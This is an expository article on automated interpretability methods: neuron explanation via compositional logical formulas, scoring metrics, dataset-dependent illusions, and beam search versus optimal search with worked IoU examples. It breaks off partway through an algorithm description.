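# Search cost and incompleteness in automated hypothesis generation for interpretability

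## How explanations are searched for, and four ways to miss one

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Its designers choose the layers and the training procedure, but training sets the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and nothing in the result describes what those numbers do. Two networks that give the same answers on a test may reach them differently, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that fails on new inputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to look inside networks as well as testing their behaviour.

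A wrong explanation can itself do harm. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) imagine a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its users believe one unit detects clouding of the lung, but it responds to markings specific to one hospital. A doctor who relies on that explanation has a bad reason to trust the diagnosis.

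Early researchers mostly worked by hand, collecting the inputs that activated one unit and looking for what they had in common. Networks with billions of parameters have millions of units, and Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that studying each one in detail is infeasible. Automated methods instead use a program to generate candidate explanations, score them and return the best one it finds. There are usually too many candidates to try them all, so the program may miss the best explanation.

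### Neurons, features and circuits

A *neuron* is a single unit in one layer of a network. For each input, it has a value called its activation, and researchers say it fires when this value is high. In an image network, a neuron typically produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the image, so researchers can see where it fires.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several things with no obvious connection, so researchers have looked for better units of meaning. Barez and colleagues define a learned *feature* as a geometric structure in a layer's activation space that correlates with a concept and causally affects how the network handles that concept. In practice, a feature is usually a direction, a weighted mix of many neurons. The most common tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as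 a combination of a few features from a very large set.

A *circuit* is a proposal about how a network's parts, such as neurons or features, work together to produce a given behaviour. If we draw the network's computation as a graph, with components as nodes and information flow between them as edges, a circuit is a subgraph proposed to produce that behaviour.

Researchers test whether a component matters by replacing its activation. *Ablation* replaces the activation with zero or with its average value. *Patching* replaces it with the value the same component took on another input. Suppose a language model correctly completes a sentence with Mary instead of John, and let M be the margin by which it favours Mary. The component's effect is M in the normal run minus M in the run with the replaced activation. A large difference means that the component carried something the answer depended on.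 Researchers can also replace all activations outside a proposed circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. This is a common way to measure *faithfulness*, meaning how closely a circuit or other explanation reproduces what the full network does.

### Four choices behind every method

Yan and colleagues write the task of explaining a neuron as one line of mathematics:

ĉ = arg max over c in C of sim(f, c; D)

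f is the neuron, C is a set of concepts, D is a set of inputs, and sim measures how well a concept matches the neuron on those inputs. The answer ĉ is the concept that matches best. They describe this as machine learning run backwards, because it searches for a human label that matches part of a network, whereas training searches for a network that matches human labels.

The formula contains four choices that we can use to describe any automated method. The *hypothesis language* is the set of building blocks and rules for making candidates, and it determines the *hypothesis space*, C. The *score* is sim. The data are D, which researchers call the *probing dataset* when they use it to observe part of a network. The *search* is the procedure used to look for the arg max.

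For example, Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for explanations of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognize scenes. Each explanation was a formula that used AND, OR and NOT to join up to ten concepts from a set of 1,105, such as "water", "river" and "blue". They tested the formulas on pictures of scenes, with annotations marking the pixels that belong to each concept. They scored each formula by *intersection over union* (IoU), which compares the pixels where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5 percent with the pixels where the formula holds. IoU is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If a neuron fires on 100 pixels, a concept covers 150 and they share 50, the IoU is 50/200, or 0.25. They used a beam search that kept ten formulas at each step.

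Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a method for finding circuits, involves the same four choices. Its building blocks are the edges of the network's graph. Its data are prompts that call for the behaviour, along with altered prompts that supply the activations for patching. It scores each edge by how much the behaviour changes when that edge is patched, and it prunes the edges that seem not to matter.

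Researchers were already using programs to explain neural networks in the 1990s. Barez and colleagues recall work that grouped the internal states of a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, and modelled its decisions as a finite-state automaton. This is a very simple program with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them.

Explanations of features are now usually English sentences. One language model reads passages on which the feature fires and writes a description. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reprints a prompt for a description of one or two sentences. Another language model then predicts from the description alone where the feature will fire, and the description is scored by how good those predictions are.

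| Explanation | Hypothesis language | Score | Data | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formula for a neuron | Annotated concepts with AND, OR, NOT | IoU | Pictures with labelled pixels | Beam search |
| Circuit | Nodes and edges of the network's graph | Change in behaviour under patching | Prompts for one task, with altered versions | Greedy pruning |
| Program | Instructions, or states and transitions | Agreement with the network | Inputs with outputs or recorded activations | Enumeration, solvers or learned guesses |
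| English sentence for a feature | Ordinary English, a sentence or two | Accuracy of predictions made from the sentence | Passages from a text corpus | A language model's proposals |

The last column matters because hypothesis spaces grow fast. With 1,105 concepts and three ways of joining them, one can build about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts, adding concepts one at a time and using none twice. A graph with n edges has 2ⁿ subgraphs, and the number of English sentences has no useful limit.

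A *complete search* finds a solution whenever the hypothesis space contains one, where a solution is a candidate that meets a stated requirement, such as an IoU above 0.2. It may stop at the first such candidate. An *optimal search* always returns a best-scoring candidate. Trying every candidate is both complete and optimal, but an optimal search can also skip whole groups of candidates if it can prove that none of them would score best. *Greedy search* makes the single change that looks best at each step and never undoes it. It is fast, but one bad early step can spoil the result. *Beam search* reduces that risk by building candidates step by step and keeping a fixed number of them, the beam width, at each step. Neither greedy search nor beam search is guaranteed to be complete or optimal.

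### Four causes of a missed explanation

Mu and Andreas assigned the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" to neuron 483 in the network they studied. As a simpler example, suppose a neuron fires only on water that is not blue, and that out of 100 image regions, 30 show blue water, 10 show water of another colour and 60 show no water. The neuron fires on the 10 regions with water of another colour, so the formula "water AND NOT blue" has an IoU of 10/10, while "water" has 10/40. A search should return the longer formula, but it might miss it for four distinct reasons.

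A method has a *language gap* when its hypothesis language can't express the right explanation. If the language has no word for "blue", or has no NOT, the right formula is not in the hypothesis space, and "water" may be the best available explanation. Network Dissection, the method that Mu and Andreas extended, allows only single concepts. It has about a thousand candidates and can try every one, so its search is optimal, but it still labelled one neuron "bullring". Longer formulas showed that this neuron fires on sports fields in general, apart from football fields, and the IoU rose from 0.05 for the single label to 0.17 for a formula of ten concepts. To test for a language gap, a researcher can look at the inputs that the best explanation gets wrong, add a building block that might cover them, and run the method again. The researcher has to guess what to add, because the output doesn't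 show what is missing.

A *search error* occurs when the right formula is in the hypothesis space and has the best score, but the search never reaches it. Suppose formulas may contain at most two concepts, and the label "mud" happens to mark 5 of the 10 regions where the neuron fires and no others. "Mud" alone then has an IoU of 0.5, twice that of "water". A search that keeps only one candidate drops "water" at the first step, and every formula it tries afterwards contains "mud". A search that keeps two candidates would retain "water" and could reach the right formula, provided no other single concept scored above "water". To detect a search error, one can hold the language, score and data fixed and compare the result with that of a wider search or, ideally, an optimal one. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) ran an optimal search and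 found that 10 to 40 percent of earlier beam-search explanations were suboptimal where concepts overlap.

Widening the search fixes only this kind of miss. Even a perfect search will return a wrong formula if the right one is missing from the language or scores lower than a wrong one, and it may do so if the two tie.

In a *scoring error*, the right explanation scores lower than a wrong one even with ample data. A popular way to check explanations is to show people the inputs on which a neuron fires most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this amounts to measuring only recall, the share of firing inputs that the description covers. By that measure, "water" and "water AND NOT blue" both score 10 out of 10. If the neuron, by some quirk, also fires on a single region of blue water, "water" scores 11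 out of 11 and "water AND NOT blue" scores 10 out of 11, so recall ranks the wrong explanation higher. IoU ranks them correctly, giving "water" 11/40 and "water AND NOT blue" 10/11.

Oikarinen and colleagues developed two general tests for scoring metrics. They took the labels for a correct concept and either deleted half of them at random, which makes the concept too narrow, or added extra labels, which makes it too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 metrics they examined passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. They present passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be sound. The direct test for a scoring error is to take a neuron whose function is already known, such as the output neuron for a class, and check whether the known answer scores highest.

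The last way to miss an explanation is the *evidence gap*, where the data contain no cases that distinguish the right explanation from a wrong one. If every picture of water in the dataset shows a brown river or a grey sea, "water" and "water AND NOT blue" pick out the same pixels and get the same score on any metric computed from them. Researchers can close the gap by finding or making pictures on which the two formulas differ, such as pictures of blue water, and checking whether the neuron fires.

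This also distinguishes an evidence gap from a scoring error, since both can produce the output "water". Once the blue lakes are in the dataset, the formulas will have different IoU scores but the same recall, because recall excludes every input on which the neuron doesn't fire.

Statistical bounds can help estimate how much data is enough, within limits. Yan and colleagues prove that if the score is accuracy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured score of every concept in C is within √(ln(2|C|/δ)/2n) of its true value, where n is the number of inputs. With a thousand concepts and 95 percent confidence, keeping the error to at most 0.05 requires about 2,100 inputs. For IoU, only inputs where the neuron fires or the concept is present count towards n. If those make up one input in twenty, about 42,000 inputs are needed, and fine-grained concepts are often much rarer than one in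 twenty.

In a further theorem, they bound the chance of picking the wrong concept, under assumptions that closely match the four causes. The desired concept must be in the set, so there is no language gap. Its true score must beat every rival's by some margin Δ, which excludes a scoring error. The method takes the maximum over the whole set, so there is no search error. The inputs must be a random sample from the distribution one cares about. Under these assumptions, the chance of error shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows. The last assumption is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because even a large dataset can lack blue water without any sign that it is missing. They also propose a stability check, which draws many new datasets from the old one with replacement and counts how often the answer changes. This can detect an answer that depends on a handful of pictures, but not a missing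 kind of picture, since resampling only reuses the existing pictures.

Telling the causes apart is harder when nobody knows the right answer in advance. Mu and Andreas report a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". This formula could be the result of a bad search, or it could accurately describe a polysemantic neuron. After looking at the pictures, they concluded that the neuron detects vertical rails, for which their dataset has no label, so they treat it as a language gap. Of the 88 neurons they judged to have a meaningful function, 28 had explanations whose terms were related visually but not in meaning.

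Two steps would settle such a case. The first is to run an optimal search with the same labels. If it returns the same formula, there was no search error. The second is to label vertical rails in the pictures and score the new concept. If it scores higher than the old formula, the explanation language lacked a concept it needed. If the neuron still fires on buses with no visible rails, it may be polysemantic after all, in which case the awkward formula was close to right.

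All of this assumes there is one right explanation to miss. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point to two published accounts of how the same model carries out the same algorithmic task. Both seemed valid, but they contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong, and the usual checks did not show which.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) give the best-known example of an explanation that depended on its data in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They fed sentences from several sources to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and read the ten sentences from each source that most activated a given neuron in the final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were event reports that began with a date,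 and those from novels described people taking out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these sources would have found a neat explanation and had no reason to doubt it.

Annotators examined sets of top-activating sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and agreed that 80 percent of the sets had a pattern, compared with 14 percent for sentences drawn at random. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text. Random directions in the activation space looked meaningful about as often as neurons did (82 percent), which casts doubt on the idea that the neurons were special.

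Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. Each dataset covers its own narrow region of BERT's space, distinct enough that a simple classifier could tell from a sentence's activations which dataset it came from. Sentences close together in that space tend to resemble each other, so a neuron's top ten sentences will share a theme whether or not the neuron encodes it. And people are quick to see patterns. They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets.

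This is mainly an evidence gap, because no single collection contained the sentences that would have refuted the explanation drawn from it. A scoring error probably contributed too, since reading only the top ten sentences is an extreme form of recall. If what neuron 221 responds to has no short description in English, there was also a language gap.

Later researchers have tried to avoid the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies only neurons tied to predicting one particular next word. It draws its examples from the Pile, a corpus assembled from many smaller ones, and each set of top examples comes from at least two of these smaller corpora. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could return for a neuron whose strongest activations occur in only one kind of text.

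A method that works from activating examples has no evidence at all when a feature is dead, meaning that no input researchers have tried activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* reports such a feature. A description based on the words most associated with the feature's output linked it to gaming and game mechanics, and the researchers used that description to activate it.

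More recent measurements suggest some caution about what a change of dataset proves. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored English explanations of features in two language models while varying the corpus, the random draw of example passages and other settings. A feature that scores well on one corpus and badly on another may be specialised, say for computer code, or the score may be noisy. To separate these possibilities, they compared the Pile with C4, another general collection of web text, where specialisation should hardly matter. On one of their scores, the ten best features on each corpus overlapped less than chance would predict. New random draws from the same corpus also reshuffled the ranking on three of the four scores, though averages over all features stayed fairly steady.

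The study covers one layer in each model and at most a few hundred features per condition, so the exact figures may not generalize. But it adds a control to the advice from 2021. One should check how much two samples from the same dataset differ before treating a difference between two datasets as a fact about the network.

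## Beam search for logical descriptions of neurons

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, labelled each neuron of an image network with a single concept, an approach that Mu and Andreas later extended to formulas. The concepts came from Broden, a dataset assembled for the paper from several collections of labelled images, with 1,197 labels for scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark particular pixels, but a scene label such as "dining room" covers the whole image. Labels can overlap, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

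Mu and Andreas adopted the IoU score and the 0.5 percent activation threshold from Bau and colleagues, who enlarged each neuron's coarse grid of activations to the size of the picture. The pixels above the threshold made up the neuron's mask, and the pixels with a given label made up the concept's mask. A neuron counted as a detector for its concept if the IoU of the two masks was above 0.04. This is a low bar, because two masks with an IoU of 0.04 share only one in 25 of the pixels they cover between them.

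Human raters then looked at the image patches that most activated each neuron of AlexNet, an early image network, and judged whether a given phrase described most of them. For neurons that people could interpret consistently, the raters accepted 71 percent of the program's labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 percent, respectively. Neurons there respond mostly to colours and textures, and the shortfall is largely because Broden has too few of these to describe them well.

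Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are the right units to label. They replaced the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, which together carry the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. In this network, individual neurons match concepts much better than random mixtures do, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues found no such difference in BERT.

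### From concepts to formulas

Mu and Andreas kept the masks and the score but enlarged the hypothesis language to include logical combinations of concepts. The mask of "A AND B" contains the pixels in both concepts' masks, the mask of "A OR B" contains the pixels in at least one, and the mask of "A AND NOT B" contains the pixels in A's mask but not in B's.

At each step, the beam search joins each of the ten formulas it has kept to every other concept in each of the three ways. It stops when the formulas reach the maximum length.

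Formulas fitted the neurons better than single concepts did. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for one concept to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten, with little to gain from longer formulas. Formulas also gave more distinct labels. With single concepts, only 42 percent of the labels were unique, and 15 neurons were labeled "pool table". With formulas of up to three concepts, 97 percent were unique. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31 percent were polysemantic.

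They used the same method on a language network that classifies whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They built the descriptions from facts such as "the second sentence contains the word *sitting*" or "the two sentences share more than half their words". Many neurons responded to crude cues of this kind. One fired when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and another when the second sentence contained "nobody".

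The better a formula fitted a neuron, the more accurate the image network was on inputs where that neuron fired (a correlation of 0.31). The language network showed the opposite relationship (−0.60). Mu and Andreas suggest that if a short formula can summarize a neuron in the language network, the neuron probably relies on a spurious cue, because the task requires more reasoning than such a formula can express.

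Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to change the networks' answers. The neuron for water that is not blue contributed strongly to the answer "swimming hole", and turning the water blue in a picture changed the answer to "grotto". When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the language network wrongly reported a contradiction. These tests are valuable because they check a formula against something other than the score that selected it. However, they cover only a few chosen cases, and one of the paper's conference reviewers regretted the lack of large-scale measurements.

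Later work gives reasons to be cautious about the gain in IoU. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) compared single concepts with three-concept formulas on six measures. Mean IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08, but the other five measures changed by at most 0.05, some up and some down. For example, the share of the neuron's mask covered by the description went from 0.14 to 0.15. La Rosa et al. point out that simply lengthening formulas can artificially raise IoU.

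The masks also keep only a neuron's strongest activations. When La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and explained each range separately, about 85 percent of 128 neurons had unrelated concepts among their labels. One neuron's labels included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. Whether concepts are unrelated is a subjective judgement, but the result suggests that the earlier figure of 31 percent polysemantic neurons applies only to the strongest activations.

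### How much of the space a beam covers

Another reviewer of Mu and Andreas warned in 2020 that building the formulas heuristically might prevent the method from finding better ones. To see how much a beam leaves out, we can use the formula that La Rosa and Gilpin give for the number of candidates. With N concepts, m connectives and a maximum length of n, it is

Σₖ₌₁ⁿ mᵏ⁻¹ · N(N − 1)…(N − k + 1)

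The product counts the ways of choosing k different concepts in order, and mᵏ⁻¹ counts the ways of choosing the connectives between them. They used a version of Broden with 1,198 concepts, three connectives and formulas of up to three concepts. The three terms of the sum are 1,198, about 4.3 million and about 15.4 billion, so the total is about 1.54 × 10¹⁰. Some of these are duplicates, such as "A OR B" and "B OR A", but each formula has at most six versions, so over two billion distinct formulas remain. With the 1,105 concepts and ten-concept formulas of Mu and Andreas, the total is about 5 × 10³⁴.

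Each new concept joins a formula at the right-hand end, so AND NOT can exclude only a single concept. The space therefore has no formula for "table AND NOT (brown AND wooden)". If a neuron responds to all tables except brown wooden ones, even an exhaustive search of this space cannot find the right description.

With a beam width of five, an ordinary beam search scored 53,775 formulas for each ResNet neuron, or about one in 290,000 of the possible formulas. This took 5,929 seconds per neuron on one graphics card. At the same pace, scoring every formula would take about 54 years per neuron.

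La Rosa and colleagues had already cut the time for beam search from about an hour per neuron to under two minutes. Their program computes an optimistic estimate of each candidate's IoU and fully scores only the candidates that could still enter the beam. But it finds the same formulas as the slower version, so it makes the same search errors.

### How a narrow beam loses the best formula

Suppose a neuron fires at 10 places, all on tables in dining rooms. Concept A, "table", covers those 10 places and 40 places on tables in other rooms. Concept B, "dining room", covers the same 10 places and 40 other places in dining rooms. Concept C, "tablecloth", covers 5 of the 10 and nothing else. Concept D, "fruit bowl", covers 4 of the other 5, plus 2 places on kitchen counters, which neither A nor B covers.

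| Formula | Firing places covered | Other places covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (table) | 10 | 40 | 10/50 = 0.20 |
| B (dining room) | 10 | 40 | 10/50 = 0.20 |
| C (tablecloth) | 5 | 0 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| D (fruit bowl) | 4 | 2 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| C OR D | 9 | 2 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| (C OR D) AND A | 9 | 0 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| A AND B | 10 | 0 | 10/10 = 1.00 |

A beam of width 2 keeps C and D after the first step and drops A and B. Every formula it builds after that contains C or D, so it can't reach "A AND B". Its best two-concept formula is "C OR D", which scores 0.75. A beam of width 3 also keeps either A or B, combines it with the other, and finds the perfect formula, "A AND B".

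With a third concept allowed, the narrow beam still finds the wrong description. It returns "(C OR D) AND A", meaning "a tablecloth or fruit bowl on a table", when the neuron detects "a table in a dining room". The description has a high IoU of 0.90, but it wrongly implies that the neuron will fire at a tablecloth on a garden table and ignore a bare table in a dining room.

The narrow beam fails here because A and B are broad concepts that are precise only when combined. The same problem occurs with real neurons. Since a neuron's mask covers 0.5 percent of the pixels, a concept that covers 10 percent can't have an IoU above 0.05, even if it includes every pixel where the neuron fires. In Mu and Andreas, the best single concept for each neuron had an average IoU of 0.059. Broad concepts therefore tend to be dropped from the beam in favour of narrow ones that match a small part of the neuron's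 behaviour well.

Neuron 30 of the ResNet that La Rosa and Gilpin studied seems to be a real case of this. The best formula is "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", with an IoU of 0.100. Beam search returned a list of three places, "balcony interior OR control tower OR dinette", with an IoU of 0.088.

### How often beam search goes wrong

La Rosa and Gilpin compared their optimal search with a beam search of width five on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-161, using formulas of up to three concepts. In a later presentation, they added a fourth image network, EfficientViT. They sorted the formulas that differed between the two searches into three categories, shown here as shares of all the differences in each network.

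| Network | Beam result not the optimal formula | Different concepts and IoU | Same concepts, different IoU | Same concepts and IoU, joined differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 76% | 6% | 17% |
| AlexNet | 23% | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| EfficientViT | 26% | 67% | 25% | 8% |

The cases in the last column are ties, where two formulas have the same IoU, so they are not search errors. Without these ties, the error rates are about 7 percent for ResNet, 23 percent for AlexNet, 28 percent for DenseNet and 24 percent for EfficientViT. The beam of width ten that Mu and Andreas used would probably make fewer errors, though it is hard to say how many.

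The rates also depend on the labels overlapping, as Broden's do. If no two concepts share a pixel, "A AND B" is always empty and "A AND NOT B" is the same as A, so only OR is useful.

Most of the differences involve different concepts, and La Rosa and Gilpin observe that these formulas often contain AND or AND NOT. They infer that beam search has trouble describing neurons that respond to something specific, such as an object in a particular setting. Their examples support this. For each of the first three networks, they list the first nine neurons on which the two searches disagree. AND without NOT appears in 20 of the 27 optimal formulas but in only 9 of those from beam search.

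Eleven of the optimal formulas have the form "(X OR Y) AND Z", but beam search returned none of that form. For neuron 7 of DenseNet, for example, the optimal formula is "(black OR blue) AND floor". Since a formula can use each concept only once, the only way to build this one is to start with "black OR blue". That partial formula covers a large part of most pictures, so it has a very low IoU and is unlikely to stay in the beam. Beam search instead returned "(floor AND black) OR swimming pool".

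Two formulas can combine the same concepts and still differ in meaning. For one neuron, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, but the optimal formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040. Both formulas cover white tables and white sinks, but the optimal one also covers sinks of other colours.

Ties can be misleading in a subtler way. For another neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which implies that the neuron responds to ball pits except in dining rooms. The dataset has flowers in dining rooms but no ball pits there, so it cannot test the exception for ball pits. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers.

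La Rosa and Gilpin treat the second formula as correct and attribute the first to beam search's inability to undo its early choices. The second is less likely to mislead, because it claims an exception only where the data contain relevant cases. But it also predicts that the neuron would fire at a ball pit in a dining room, which has not been tested. The two formulas pick out exactly the same pixels, so the score gives no reason to prefer either. Deciding between them would require a picture of a ball pit in a dining room.

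### Whether a small gain matters

The gains from optimal search are small. Among the ResNet neurons for which the two searches gave different formulas, the mean IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with optimal search. The means were 0.046 and 0.049 for AlexNet, and 0.039 and 0.041 for DenseNet. Averaged over all the ResNet neurons, the gain was less than 0.0004. By comparison, moving from single concepts to three-concept formulas raised IoU by about 0.03. Beam search seems good enough for comparing the average interpretability of two layers.

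Relying on beam search is less safe for understanding a particular neuron. For neuron 56 of ResNet, beam search returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.045, while the optimal formula was "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with an IoU of 0.051. Under the first formula, the neuron should fire at a bedside lamp, but under the optimal one it should fire at a dining chair and not at the lamp. Someone trying to change the network's answer by pasting an object into a picture would choose a different object depending on which formula they had.

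A label that omits a concept can also hide a neuron from someone searching for that concept. For neuron 87, beam search returned "(alley OR corridor) AND NOT wall", with an IoU of 0.079, while the optimal formula was "(floor AND corridor) OR alley", with an IoU of 0.091. A researcher who searched the beam's labels for neurons that respond to floors would miss this one. Mu and Andreas warned against treating the absence of an explanation as proof that a network does not encode a concept. They were referring to concepts that the annotators never labelled, but search errors also justify this caution.

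However, such small differences may not be real. To be 95 percent sure that a gap of 0.004 between two given formulas is not due to chance, we would need to know each score to within 0.002. By the bound that Yan and colleagues derive for IoU, that takes about 550,000 independent inputs where the neuron fires or the formula holds. This is a worst-case figure, since scores near zero vary less than the bound assumes and two formulas scored on the same pictures share some of their error. But neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so a million pixels may be equivalent to only a few hundred independent inputs. The average scene label in the original Broden has just 38 pictures, so a few unusual ones could determine which formula scores higher.

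The measured advantage of an optimal search might be inflated. The search picks the highest of some 15 billion scores, and part of the winner's lead may come from quirks of the dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues advise evaluating explanations on data not used to find them. La Rosa and Gilpin used the same pictures to find the formulas and to compare them, so their figures show which formula fits Broden better but can't establish which would fit new pictures better.

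Many of the differences also concern neurons that none of these formulas describe well. Of the nine optimal formulas printed for DenseNet, seven have an IoU below 0.04, the level that Bau and colleagues required for a detector. La Rosa and Gilpin call it debatable whether optimality matters for such neurons. The method always returns a formula, even when there is nothing to explain. On untrained networks, La Rosa and colleagues got labels such as "black OR blue OR grey". DenseNet's 39 percent is therefore less worrying than it looks. ResNet's 9 percent probably includes more errors that would mislead someone, because all nine of the formulas printed for it have an IoU above 0.04.

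I think the changes in meaning matter more than the gain in IoU, but they are also a reason to distrust any single formula, including the optimal one. If two different descriptions of a neuron score 0.045 and 0.051, the data only weakly favour the second. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest returning all the formulas whose scores fall within some distance of the best. A researcher could then look for pictures on which those formulas disagree. For neuron 56, testing a few pictures of lamps in bedrooms would be more useful than comparing IoU scores to the third decimal place.

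## Searches that guarantee the best description of a neuron

To measure how often beam search fails, La Rosa and Gilpin first had to find the best of about 15 billion formulas for each neuron. On ResNet-18 with the Broden labels, their program computed the exact IoU of only 47 formulas per neuron on average, about a thousandth as many as plain beam search. It ruled out the rest by proving that none could have a higher IoU than the formula it returned.

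### Ruling out formulas without scoring them

The program sorts formulas into groups by how they begin. One group might contain every formula that starts with "fruit bowl" and continues only with AND. For each group, the program computes an *admissible bound*, an estimate of the best score in the group that is never too low. If the bound is below a score that some formula is known to reach, the best formula can't be in the group, so the program discards it.

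The neuron from the previous section fires at 10 places, all on tables in dining rooms, and "fruit bowl" covers 4 of them. Adding concepts to "fruit bowl" with AND can only remove places, so no formula built this way covers more than 4 of the firing places. The union in the IoU always includes all 10, so the IoU of these formulas can't exceed 4/10. The program can skip them once it has found "tablecloth OR fruit bowl", which scores 0.75.

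"Table" covers all 10 places where the neuron fires and 40 where it doesn't, so it scores only 10/50, or 0.20, and a narrow beam search drops it. But its upper bound under AND is 10/10, because adding another concept might remove all 40 wrong places. A search that ranks groups by their bounds keeps "table" and can then find "table AND dining room".

*Best-first search* always works on the group with the highest bound. It splits that group into smaller ones by choosing the next concept and connective, and computes a bound for each. When a group contains a single finished formula, the program computes its exact score. The search ends when no groups are left.

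This program always returns a best formula. Let F be a formula with the highest score in the space, s. Some group contains F at the start, and splitting that group leaves F in one of the parts. Since bounds are never too low, the group containing F always has a bound of at least s. The program discards a group only if its bound is below a score that some formula reaches, and no formula scores above s, so it never discards F. Since the space is finite, the program eventually scores F and returns either F or another formula with the same score.

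The proof holds for any order in which the program considers the groups. The order affects only speed, as does the tightness of the bounds. A bound of 1 for every group would be admissible, but the program would then have to try nearly every description.

### Splitting the IoU into exact and uncertain parts

To get tighter bounds, La Rosa and Gilpin divide the labelled places in the dataset, meaning pixels in particular pictures, into those with exactly one label and those with several. For a formula L, they count four things:

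- I₁ and I₂ are the places where L holds and the neuron fires, with one label and with several labels respectively.
- E₁ and E₂ are the places where L holds but the neuron doesn't fire, again with one label and with several.

If the neuron fires at |N| places in all, then

IoU(L) = (I₁ + I₂) / (|N| + E₁ + E₂)

This equals the ordinary IoU exactly, because a formula built from OR, AND and AND NOT can't hold at a place that has none of its concepts. A connective such as "implies" would break the equality, since "dog implies white" also holds wherever there is no dog.

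Places with one label are easy to handle. If a place has only the label "dog", then "dog OR white" and "dog AND NOT white" hold there, and "dog AND white" does not. For these places, OR therefore adds the counts of its two sides, AND gives zero, and AND NOT keeps the count of its left-hand side.

Places with several labels are harder, because the program would have to compare the masks pixel by pixel to measure how much two concepts overlap. It uses limits on the overlap instead. Suppose the neuron fires at s places with several labels, of which formula L covers a and concept k covers b.

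| New formula | Covers at least | Covers at most |
|---|---|---|
| L OR k | the larger of a and b | a + b, but no more than s |
| L AND k | a + b − s, or 0 if that is negative | the smaller of a and b |
| L AND NOT k | a − b, or 0 if that is negative | the smaller of a and s − b |

For example, if L covers 6 of 10 places and k covers 7, they must share at least 3 and can share at most 6. The same reasoning limits their overlap in places where the neuron doesn't fire. The program calculates the upper estimate of the IoU from the largest possible intersection and the smallest possible number of wrong places. It calculates the lower estimate from the smallest possible intersection and the largest possible number of wrong places.

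Suppose, in an example adapted from La Rosa and Gilpin's presentation, that a neuron fires at five places, four of which have several labels. Among the places with several labels, "dog" and "white" each cover two where the neuron fires and one where it doesn't. Among the places with one label, each covers one where the neuron doesn't fire, and "white" also covers one where it does. For "dog OR white", I₁ is exactly 1 and E₁ is exactly 2, while I₂ is between 2 and 4 and E₂ is between 1 and 2. The IoU is therefore between 3/9 and 5/8.

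The program also needs bounds for formulas it has not finished building. It computes separate bounds for continuing with OR alone, AND alone, AND NOT alone or a mixture. For OR, it assumes that the next concepts will be the ones that overlap most with the neuron in each picture and that they will add no wrong places. These concepts may differ between pictures, so there may be no real formula that reaches the bound. For AND, it assumes every wrong place might disappear. For AND NOT, wrong places with only one label must stay, because no other label could exclude them.

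In the dining-room example, these rules exclude most continuations of "table". The 40 places that "table" wrongly covers have no other label, so neither OR nor AND NOT can remove them. Continuations that use only these two operators can score at most 10/50, or 0.20, and only those that include AND can score higher.

These bounds work because formulas are short. La Rosa and Gilpin note that with no limit on length, the bound would approach 1 for every group.

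### The search step by step

The program can compute the estimates by applying the limits to each picture and adding up the results, or by adding up the counts first and applying the limits once. The second way takes much less computation but is less precise. Suppose one concept overlaps with the neuron on 100 pixels in one picture and on none in another, and a second concept does the opposite. Based on the totals, joining the concepts with AND could cover up to 100 firing pixels, but applying the limits to each picture gives the correct answer of zero.

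The algorithm uses both:

1. It computes the four counts for every concept.
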